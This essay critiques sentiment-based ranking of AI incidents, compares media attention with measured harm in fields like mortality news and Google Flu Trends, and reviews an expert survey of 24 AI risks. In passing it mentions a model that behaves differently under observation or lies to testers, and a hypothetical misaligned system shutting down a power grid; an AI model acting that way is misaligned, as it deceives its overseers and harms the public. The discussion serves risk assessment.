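Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni's *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analysed incident records that the OECD's monitor had gathered from news stories. The records covered January 2014 to October 2024 and averaged about 150 words. VADER labelled 61.2% of them positive, 36.7% negative and 2.1% neutral, with a mean score of +0.19. The researchers also used software to group the records by subject, and mean scores varied widely between groups.

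| Subject | Records | Mean score | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety and YouTube | 102 | −0.326 | Negative (67.6%) |
| Self-driving cars and Tesla | 198 | −0.140 | Negative (57.6%) |
| ChatGPT and generative AI | 200 | +0.586 | Positive (85.0%) |
| US government AI | 94 | +0.633 | Positive (87.2%) |

Raghupathi and colleagues suggest that the scores are positive because journalists and regulators write in a balanced, analytical style, even about harm. They warn that the differences between subjects probably reflect the sources and journalistic conventions rather than an objective assessment of harm. But a balanced style should produce scores near zero, and the mean for generative AI, +0.586, is far above that.

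### Why so many records scored as positive

A simpler explanation is the word list, which gives "intelligence" a value of 2.1 and "safety" 1.8, presumably because the raters were thinking of clever people and of being safe. One mention of "artificial intelligence" in an otherwise neutral text therefore results in a score of +0.48. If a record contained the sentence about the injured operator and mentioned artificial intelligence twice, its total would be −3.8 + 4.2 = 0.4, and VADER would score it +0.10 and label it positive.

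The phrase probably appears more often in some records than in others, so it could change the order of the subjects as well as raise the mean. When the researchers sorted the records into three broad groups, "intelligence" was among the most typical words of the general group, which had a mean of +0.216. It was not among the most typical words of the self-driving group, which had a mean of −0.077. Those included "Tesla", "car" and "crash", but also "safety", so the error raises some self-driving scores too.

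The general group's typical words also included "Amazon", which has a value of 0.7. These values could affect a ranking of AI risks by making a subject look less negative when its reports name a particular company or use the full phrase "artificial intelligence".

The way the researchers prepared the text may have caused more errors. They put it in lower case, removed special characters and common words, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. These steps help software find topics, but they remove cues that VADER needs, such as "not", "but" and "very", which are all on the standard list of common words the researchers used.

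"The regulator had not approved the software" scores −0.33, but it scores +0.42 without "not". Raghupathi and colleagues do not specify whether they ran VADER on the original text or the reduced version, so this problem may have affected their results. It certainly affects scores from the GDELT Project, which monitors world news. *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM* says that the project used VADER's word list without the rules for negation and emphasis.

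LIWC, another word-list program, gave different results for the same records. It rates emotional tone from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more positive text. Discrimination averaged 28.4, physical harm 32.1, misinformation 38.2 and privacy 45.6. These four categories contain 60% of the records. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), a comparison of sentiment tools, counts a text as positive only if it scores at least 55 on LIWC. All four averages are more than 9 points below that threshold.

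### Inconsistencies in the study's figures

The yearly counts in the Fordham study add up to the expected 3,494, but they are inconsistent with its comparison of the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Raghupathi and colleagues give 1,288 records for the earlier period, but their yearly counts already total 1,770 by the end of 2021.

The researchers also report that incidents rose 4.6-fold, from 12.0 to 95.9 a month, but that is an eightfold rise. They describe the median sentiment score as roughly zero both before and after the release, which is hard to reconcile with 61.2% of all records scoring at least 0.05.

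The averages for each subject may still be right, but these contradictions are a reason to recompute them from the original records before relying on them. Reports about endangered children plausibly use more negative words than reports about government policy. The overall mean of +0.19 is weak evidence that the press describes AI incidents favourably.

There is better evidence that AI news in general leans positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classed most as neutral, 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. That sample covers all AI news, including product launches, so it does not show how journalists write about harm.

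### How accurate newer tools are

On tweets, the kind of text VADER was designed for, Hutto and Gilbert measured an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for an individual person, taking the average rating of 20 people as the correct answer. On sentences from *New York Times* opinion pieces, VADER's F1 score was only 0.55, compared with 0.65 for an individual person. News is much closer to those opinion pieces than to tweets, so the result for tweets is weak evidence of how well VADER would score reports of AI harm.

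Word lists also work poorly when a text describes something upsetting without naming an emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested VADER on short stories written to convey eight emotions without using emotion words. The median score had the wrong sign for six of the eight. Stories of grief scored +0.058 and stories of rage +0.044, while stories of amazement scored −0.450. Incident summaries are similar to these stories, since they usually describe what happened but not how anyone felt.

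Developers train a classifier by showing it thousands of texts that people have labelled and adjusting its internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. It can learn that "intelligence" is neutral in "artificial intelligence" and that a "dumpster fire" usually has nothing to do with fire. VADER, which uses a fixed word list instead, gave a review that called a product "garbage" and "a dumpster fire" a score of +0.44 in Kelber's tutorial, the same score it gives the word "good".

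*More than a Feeling* (Hartmann, Heitmann and colleagues, 2023) introduced SiEBERT, a classifier that labelled 93.2% of texts correctly on average across 15 datasets. SiEBERT chooses only between positive and negative, so it would have to give a neutral incident report one of those labels. Its accuracy on reviews and social media posts also may not carry over to incident reports.

A general-purpose language model can score sentiment without special training. The analyst describes the labels in a prompt and the model picks one. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with word lists on 47,925 tweets and news headlines that people had rated for sentiment and other qualities. The language models' answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for English word lists.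 Those models are now several generations old, so current ones probably do better.

Newer tools still make systematic errors. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* found that software misses more of the emotion in men's writing than in women's. If men wrote most of the posts about one risk and women most of the posts about another, the first risk could seem less alarming than it should. More varied training data might reduce that error.

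### What a perfect tone score would leave out

Better software would fix the errors caused by slang, lost negations and the value given to "intelligence". But it should score the sentence about the deceptive model at zero, because that sentence is neutral in tone, and the robot attack should still score far below zero. An analyst who ranked the attack first based on these scores could be wrong even though the software worked correctly.

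Tone depends on wording, so the same event can be described in different tones. An engineer might write that a model "produced inconsistent outputs under observation", while a columnist describing the same test might write that it "lied to the people testing it". Engineers write most of the first reports of technical failures, so those failures may seem mild until someone else retells them.

Even a perfect tone score would not include the probability or scale of a harm. VADER's word list can reverse the effect of scale, because several words for harm have milder scores in the plural. "Accident" scores −2.1 and "accidents" −1.3, while "abduction" scores −2.8 and "abductions" −2.0. The ten raters judged each word alone, so nothing required them to rate several accidents as worse than one.

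An analyst could ask a language model to extract the number of victims or a stated probability from an article, which would be useful but is a different measurement from tone. Tone can still carry some information about harm, since people often write more negatively about worse events. News sentiment has also agreed with expert methods on which jobs AI could automate. An analyst would have to check for that agreement on each new subject, because they can't tell from the score alone whether it exists.

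### Tone and stance

Sentiment is also a poor guide to what political scientists call stance, a writer's position for or against something. Someone who writes "I'm delighted that the city has banned face recognition" sounds cheerful but opposes face recognition. "It's disgraceful that patients are still waiting for this diagnostic software" is an angry sentence from someone who wants more AI.

In *Sentiment Is Not Stance*, Bestvater and Monroe (2023) tested whether sentiment scores could be used to measure stance in political writing, including open-ended survey answers and social media posts. Tone and stance often didn't match, so the scores added noise and could lead to wrong conclusions about people's opinions. Bestvater and Monroe recommend measuring stance towards a named target directly.

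The choice of target matters a great deal when scoring sentiment in writing about AI. A public comment might praise a proposed safety law, criticise the companies that oppose it and express fear of the systems it would regulate. A single tone score cannot represent both the positive stance towards the law and the negative stance towards the companies. If many people sent grateful comments supporting the law, a sentiment-weighted ranking would lower the priority of the danger they wanted the law to prevent.

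Even an accurate measure of stance would not measure hazard. An illustrator can oppose an image generator because it takes her work, without thinking it could injure anyone. A researcher can support AI development and still think it has a real chance of causing a catastrophe. Analysts can use stance to find out which policies people want, but they have to ask separately how dangerous people think something is.

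### How averages hide the worst reports

Averaging scores loses more information. Suppose a database has 100 reports about companion chatbots. Of these, 95 describe minor problems in cheerful product-news language and score +0.3, while five describe deaths and score −0.9. The mean is (95 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.9) ÷ 100 = +0.24. Another 100 reports, all about billing errors, each score −0.1. A ranking by average negativity puts billing errors above the chatbots because the positive scores of the 95 mild reports outweigh the negative scores of the five about deaths.

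The Fordham averages could hide extremely negative reports in the same way. VADER labelled 85% of the 200 generative AI records positive, leaving 30 neutral or negative. Even if all 30 scored −0.9, the group's mean could still be +0.586 if the other 170 averaged about +0.85. A 150-word record can easily score that high, since its word scores only need to total 6.2.

Multiplying the average by the number of records makes the result stranger. If an analyst reverses the sign so that higher means more negative, child safety scores 102 × 0.326 = 33, self-driving scores 198 × 0.140 = 28 and generative AI scores 200 × −0.586 = −117. Another 100 generative AI incidents with the same average tone would lower that score to −176, so generative AI would appear safer the more often it caused harm.

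An analyst can avoid that result by counting positive scores as zero, so mild reports no longer cancel out grave ones. Listing the most negative reports separately would also bring the five chatbot deaths to the top. Both methods still select reports by their wording, so a death described in flat clinical language could remain far down the list.

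## How well attention has tracked measured harm in other fields

Few AI harms have an independent count to compare with their coverage. Deaths and flu cases are counted independently, and investigators have tested some alleged product faults directly. These fields show how much a ranking by attention can differ from a ranking by measured harm, and when the two are similar.

### Causes of death in two newspapers

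Combs and Slovic (1979) read alternate months of two local newspapers over a year, looking for the 41 causes of death whose frequency students had estimated in the 1978 study. The papers were from opposite coasts of the United States, the *Register-Guard* of Eugene, Oregon, and the *Standard-Times* of New Bedford, Massachusetts. The table shows eight of the 41 causes; Slovic and colleagues reprint the full list. The last column divides the number of *Register-Guard* articles by the annual number of deaths.

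| Cause | Deaths a year | Articles (*Register-Guard*) | Articles (*Standard-Times*) | *Register-Guard* articles per 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 46 | 25 | 6 |
| Cancer | 328,000 | 26 | 15 | 8 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 55,350 | 180 | 73 | 325 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 36 | 20 | 146 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 329 | 199 | 1,744 |
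| Drowning | 7,380 | 45 | 37 | 610 |

Diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicide, yet both newspapers published far more articles about homicide. Per death, homicide got nearly 300 times as many articles as disease in the *Register-Guard* and about 235 times as many in the *Standard-Times*. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long, so the gap would roughly double if measured in words.

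The two newspapers' article counts for the different causes correlated at 0.98, although their readers lived 3,000 miles apart. This agreement came from a shared idea of what makes a story, so checking one outlet against the other would not show whether either was accurate.

Much of the gap comes from how likely newspapers are to report each kind of death. The *Register-Guard* reported 36 tornado deaths in 184 days, which Lichtenstein and colleagues thought might be every tornado death in the country on those dates, but no deaths from diabetes. It also reported nearly ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Official records probably miss some suicides, so the mismatch between coverage and actual deaths may be even larger.

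Among the three big diseases, however, coverage was close to proportional to deaths. Heart disease, cancer and stroke each got six to eight articles per 100,000 deaths in the *Register-Guard*, and article counts in both newspapers ranked the three in the right order. *Online health information*, a study of British and American newspapers, also supports the idea that the deadliest diseases get the most coverage, though it looked only at articles about finding health information online. Article counts seem to be a better guide to deaths when comparing two diseases than when comparing a disease with a crime.

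Article counts also track deaths better when the death tolls differ enormously. In the three datasets that Pachur reanalysed, causes that killed more people tended to rank higher in media coverage. The deadliest cause on a list was expected to rank above the least deadly in coverage by 48% to 74% of the list's length. But those lists ran from botulism to heart disease, which kills several hundred thousand times as many people, and most people could rank those two without counting articles.

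### Causes of death in national news

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) made a similar comparison for 2023, using the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It covered 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of American deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from those causes but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

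Those two ratios are probably too high. Acisu (2025) explains in a methods note, also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, that the count included articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts. The terrorism ratio therefore divides worldwide news, including coverage of Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel, by domestic deaths. The homicide search included terms such as "assault" and "violent crime", which would also find articles about crimes that killed nobody.

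The neglect of chronic disease is harder to dismiss. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths but got 2.8% of the *New York Times* coverage, even though the search also included articles about prevention and treatment. Acisu repeated the analysis with more than 200 American news sources and found similar shares, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism.

*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (World Economic Forum, 2019) describes an earlier comparison, which found that the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* overrepresented homicide 31-fold and terrorism almost 4,000-fold. Terrorism kills so few people that one attack can change the ratio severalfold, so the difference between 4,000 and 18,000 does not mean that newspapers had become more than four times as biased.

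Our World in Data attributes the mismatch mainly to novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a daily headline about it would never change, whereas each murder has its own victim and story. Readers also prefer such stories, so publishers have a reason to run more of them.

A biased count could still be useful if it rose and fell with the harm. Isch's *Death in the news* compared monthly deaths from 14 risks with coverage by major American publishers from 1999 to 2020. The coverage included 823,406 articles, according to CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog*. Changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to deaths, but coverage of cancer did not. A sudden increase in articles about a risk is therefore very weak evidence that the risk has grown.

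Public impressions of trends can be just as unreliable. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, even though crime fell a great deal over that period.

Isch also measured tone and found that articles about sensational risks such as terrorism were more negative, while those about chronic illness were closer to neutral. Homicide had about one article for every three deaths and heart disease had one for every 323. Weighting articles by negativity would have widened this gap of about 100 to 1.

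The choice of categories also matters. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) grouped deaths by underlying cause, such as tobacco or poor diet, instead of by the disease on the death certificate. The rank correlation between deaths and media attention was close to zero (−0.02). Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but got the least coverage of any cause listed. Firearms got more coverage than tobacco, toxic agents and microbes combined.

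### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google Flu Trends was meant to provide it sooner.

Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, seemed to work for a while. But in the winter of 2012–13, it predicted more than double the share that the CDC recorded. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the Google estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

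One explanation at the time was that alarming news about flu had led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues accepted that this might have contributed, but one winter's panic could not explain two years of overestimates. They identified two deeper problems.

"The Parable of Google Flu" attributes part of Google Flu Trends' error to "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large dataset can replace conventional measurement. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match the flu season by chance or because they also peak in winter, as searches about high-school basketball do. The engineers removed the obvious cases by hand, but the system still partly detected winter instead of flu. It missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual season.

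The other problem was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and by early 2012 it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. These changes probably prompted more flu-related searches, which raised the model's estimates of flu.

The searches did contain useful information. Google Flu Trends had an average error of 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a projection from the CDC's own two-week-old figures, but a model that combined the two reduced the error to 0.232, about a quarter lower than the CDC projection alone. Because doctors were still counting patients, Google could have regularly recalibrated its estimates against the official figures, and Lazer and colleagues concluded that doing so could have prevented most of the problems.

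### Drug side effects on social media

Drug regulators rely on doctors, companies and patients to report suspected side effects, and many never do. WEB-RADR, a European research project that ran from 2014 to 2017, investigated whether social media could fill some of the gaps.

For the project, Caster and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 75 drugs. They used a list of 200 side-effect signals that experts had already validated, and collected 4.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts that mentioned the drugs. They used software to identify possible side effects in the posts, and standard statistical methods to look for drugs and symptoms that appeared together unusually often. They ran the same methods on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of reported side effects.

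The study measured how often each method gave a higher score to a genuine signal than to a drug and symptom with no established link. Guessing would succeed half the time. Social media data succeeded 47% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing, while VigiBase succeeded 64% to 69% of the time. At best, social media data flagged 31 of the 200 signals before experts recognised them, compared with 66 for VigiBase.

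The failure was partly due to the software, which often misread informal descriptions of symptoms. Better language models might now change the result, but they could not detect side effects that nobody posted about or that patients mistook for symptoms of their illness.

The project's later recommendations were more favourable to social media for a few narrow subjects, including the misuse of medicines and their use in pregnancy. People may be more willing to discuss drug misuse with strangers online than with a doctor, and clinical trials usually exclude pregnant women. Formal reports on these subjects are scarcer, so even a little extra information from social media can be valuable.

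### Complaints about Toyota cars

In August 2009, a Toyota-made Lexus accelerated out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people inside. News programmes broadcast a passenger's emergency call. Toyota then recalled millions of cars, and Congress held hearings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, received sharply more complaints of unintended acceleration, some describing events from long before the publicity.

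Many people suspected a fault in the electronic throttle. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine it, and the two agencies published their results in February 2011. NASA found no electronic fault that could explain the reports of dangerous acceleration, though it cautioned that this did not rule one out. NHTSA also examined data recorders from 58 cars that had crashed after supposedly accelerating by themselves. In more than half, the driver had not braked, which suggests that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

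The publicity had made drivers more likely to report problems, so complaints could rise without any rise in incidents. The coverage also suggested a cause, so a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal had a reason to blame the electronics.

The complaints did have some basis, however. Floor mats could trap the accelerator, as one did in the San Diego crash, and some pedals were slow to spring back. Owners' complaints led NHTSA to investigate the mats in 2007, two years before the story became national news. In 2014 Toyota admitted it had misled customers about both defects and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. The electronics also remained in dispute. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found against Toyota after hearing expert testimony about flaws in its software.

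The earlier, smaller set of complaints may therefore have been more informative than the many that followed. Owners who complained early had less reason to do so unless something had happened to them, and they had not yet heard a theory about the cause.

### The EPA's "Unfinished Business"

In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency published "Unfinished Business", a report on whether it was working on the right problems. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecosystem damage, and losses such as damaged property.

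The agency's spending and effort matched public concern better than they matched its staff's risk rankings. Hazardous waste sites worried the public a lot and took up much of the agency's effort, but the staff considered their risks low to medium. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, worried people much less, although the staff ranked it among the leading cancer risks. The staff also thought that global warming and the thinning of the ozone layer deserved more attention than they were getting.

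This was partly because the agency carries out laws that Congress passes, and Congress responds to voters. The Superfund law that followed Love Canal had committed the agency to cleaning up waste sites, whatever its staff thought of the risk.

The staff's rankings are a weaker standard than death certificates, because the participants had little data on many of the problems and had to use their judgment. Their ranking of radon has held up well, since the agency later estimated that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States.

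The staff also ranked the risks that remained under existing controls. A problem could therefore rank low because the agency had already spent heavily on controlling it, and cutting that spending could bring the danger back. The same difficulty affects any comparison of attention with present harm, because attention sometimes leads people to reduce the harm.

### Early warnings that proved correct

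In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River without adding chemicals to stop the pipes from corroding. Residents soon complained that the water was discoloured and smelled bad. Officials told them for more than a year that it was safe. In September 2015 the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha reported that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had risen from 2.4% to 4.9% since the switch.

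The residents correctly identified the source of the danger long before the authorities accepted it. But lead has no colour, taste or smell at these levels, so their complaints could not show how much the children were absorbing. Measuring the harm required blood tests. If the corroding pipes had released lead without discolouring the water, there might have been few complaints.

News reports gave an early warning of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. In November 2002 a Canadian system that scans the world's news for signs of epidemics picked up reports of an unusual outbreak in southern China. The Chinese government did not officially report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. A few local articles were enough to justify an investigation, but nobody could have predicted from the number of articles that the disease would spread to more than two dozen countries.

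### When attention was informative, and whether AI meets the conditions

Newspaper coverage put heart disease, cancer and stroke in the right order because reporters treated all three similarly. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a comparison within one type of harm, such as voice-cloning scams in two neighbouring countries with similar newspapers. Ranking deepfakes, biased lending and loss of control together is more like comparing homicide with diabetes, two causes of death that reporters treat very differently.

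Search data improved flu estimates when researchers could correct them against doctors' records. Few comparable records exist for AI harms, though California's mandatory reports of self-driving collisions are one example. OpenAI's figure for users who show signs of suicidal planning could become another if the company and its competitors published it regularly. Without regular measurements of harm, analysts can't tell when the relationship between attention and harm has changed. That relationship probably changes often, because AI products and the software that monitors AI news both change quickly. The OECD's switch to a new classifier in November 2024 could affect its counts much as Google's search suggestions affected its flu estimates.

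Flint's residents and the Toyota owners who complained about floor mats had direct experience of the problem. People who lose money to a scam or watch a relative become dependent on a chatbot are in a similar position, and their reports deserve investigation even when there are only a few. Someone denied a loan by a faulty program may not recognize the cause, like a patient who mistakes a side effect for the illness. An increase in complaints after a widely reported AI scandal would need the same caution as the Toyota complaints of 2010.

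The debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, may be a closer precedent for AI, because nobody has direct experience of an AI catastrophe. In the 1970s, scientists publicly raised the remote possibility that a newly created organism might escape and cause disease. According to an account quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the most frightening scenarios then got the most publicity, and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Leading researchers soon regretted having raised the subject.

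In 50 years of experiments, no one has shown that such an organism caused an epidemic, but we cannot tell from this how large the original hazard was. The public attention may have been excessive, or the strict laboratory rules that resulted from the scientists' warnings may have prevented an accident.

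## How AI risks rank by news coverage, public concern and expert estimates

There is no independent count of most AI harms, so the best substitute is to ask specialists how likely each harm is and how bad it could be. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

### How the experts made their estimates

The researchers used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance.

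The 24 risks are the subdivisions of the seven domains in the AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely harm at each level was by late 2030. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

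| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
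| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that led the study. A risk that killed nobody but ended privacy worldwide would therefore count as catastrophic.

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

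### The chance of catastrophe by 2030

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The table shows seven risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the main results include them.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
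| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

The misalignment figure comes from the researchers' statement that mitigation lowered it by eight points, to 9%. The trade publication PPC Land reports the 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information.

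"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, and "competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. These categories overlap. If a misaligned system used its hacking ability to shut down a continent's power grid, an expert could count the event under misalignment or dangerous capabilities, so the 17% may not include every catastrophe that misalignment could cause.

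The order of the top risks is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the first two almost coincide and the five highest severity scores differ by only 0.05 points. The study supports the claim that experts considered dangerous capabilities more likely than false information to end in catastrophe, though even those two intervals overlap slightly. There is not enough evidence in it to conclude that dangerous capabilities are worse than weapons and cyberattacks.

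Mean severity is a poor guide to expected harm because the severity levels are so unequal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm, while another has an even chance of causing minor or catastrophic harm. The first has a mean severity of 4 and the second 3.5, so ranking by mean severity would put the first risk higher. But the first can cost at most $10 billion, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion.

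The chance of catastrophe is therefore a more useful measure than mean severity. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion adds $10 billion to the expected loss, the same as a certain loss at the top of the severe range. False information is in the top five risks by mean severity and misalignment is not, but misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe.

Even the chance of catastrophe does not fully measure expected harm, because the top level of harm has no upper limit. It includes both a million deaths and human extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many people. Misalignment and environmental harm have about the same chance of reaching that level, but their expected harm could differ enormously if one is much more likely to far exceed the minimum for that level.

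### How top concerns differed from severity ratings

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen each one, so even the most common choice had only about twice that share.

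Competitive dynamics and false information ranked among the five most severe risks but not among the five most common concerns. The gap was much wider for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth in concern and 20th in severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain part of this. Experts chose from all 24 risks, including many outside their own field, where they may have relied on whatever came to mind most easily. Stories about people who become attached to a chatbot are easy to remember. If the experts relied on such stories, they made the same kind of error as the students who thought homicide killed more people than diabetes.

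But the researchers also suggest that some concerns involve harms the severity scale does not fully capture. Overreliance fits this explanation well because none of the ten kinds of harm covers loneliness, emotional dependence or declining skills. The two rankings also come from different groups, since only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance were eligible to rate its severity. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that salience misled the experts, but it does show that asking experts what worries them cannot replace asking how likely and severe each harm is.

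### How far to trust the estimates

Even with pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5%. One of them is harm to AI systems themselves, although none of the ten kinds of harm included AI systems. Several experts said their ratings of this risk reflected uncertainty about the question. This risk barely fits the scale and still reached 5%, so part of that minimum probably comes from the method.

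The response format could produce such a minimum. An expert who had no idea might divide the 100 points equally, giving catastrophe 20%. If a quarter of the experts did this and the rest gave catastrophe zero, the average would be 5%. Nobody has shown that the experts answered this way, but small averages on this scale deserve less trust than large ones.

The definitions of catastrophe also set a much higher threshold for deaths than for financial losses. American agencies commonly value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, the threshold of a million deaths equals a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold.

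The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after tests with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left no level for a loss of $50 billion. Experts could also reach the new threshold by adding up ordinary losses. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures, or $100 billion over five years. Most readers who see the word "catastrophe" would probably not think of thousands of unfair hiring and loan decisions.

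It is also unclear what AI should be compared with. Vasco Grilo, a reader of *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the forum post announcing the study (Slattery, 2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they barely changed, the experts might be attributing to AI dangers that would exist without it. A panellist raised a similar question about biased medical software. A program that underestimates some patients' kidney disease may cause deaths by delaying their transplants, but the alternative could be an expensive test that those patients would never get. The number of deaths that AI adds could therefore be very different from the total.

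The choice of participants may have raised the estimates. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI risk are more likely to answer a long survey about it, and specialists in a danger may be especially concerned about it. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe. Only nine participants worked for companies that build the most advanced AI, so few would have seen unreleased systems.

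Forecasters have given much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues report that participants in forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is more than 60 times the top of that range. Part of the gap comes from how catastrophe was defined, since one tournament required 800 million deaths. In earlier research, specialists also tended to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, who are people with unusually good prediction records.

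That record mostly covers more ordinary events, so it does not prove that superforecasters are right about catastrophes. The specialists may know of dangers that generalists miss. The researchers also say that their averages are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. But the question they cite covers any AI event that causes 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and 1,000 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since 2% would count as consistent with 20%.

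The researchers warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably linked. One cyberattack, for example, could count towards several of them. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Taken at face value, the averages imply only that the chance of some AI catastrophe by late 2030 is at least 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

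Averages also hide sharp disagreement between experts. They disagreed most about risks with no past cases, including misalignment. Some thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current AI designs. An average of 17% could mean that most experts gave estimates near 17%, or that two-thirds said 5% and one-third said 41%.

These figures are a useful benchmark because the experts had to judge the probability and severity of every risk separately on the same scale, which newspaper editors don't do when choosing stories. But nobody can check the estimates against outcomes until 2030, and the experts read the same news as everyone else. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the study identifies what experts think deserves attention now and does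 not predict that the harms will happen.

### How the public compares with AI researchers

Surveys that ask the public and AI experts the same questions usually find the public more worried. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. These included privacy loss, economic instability, terrorist use of AI weapons and the collapse of civilisation. On average, the voters considered the risks more likely and more damaging than the researchers did.

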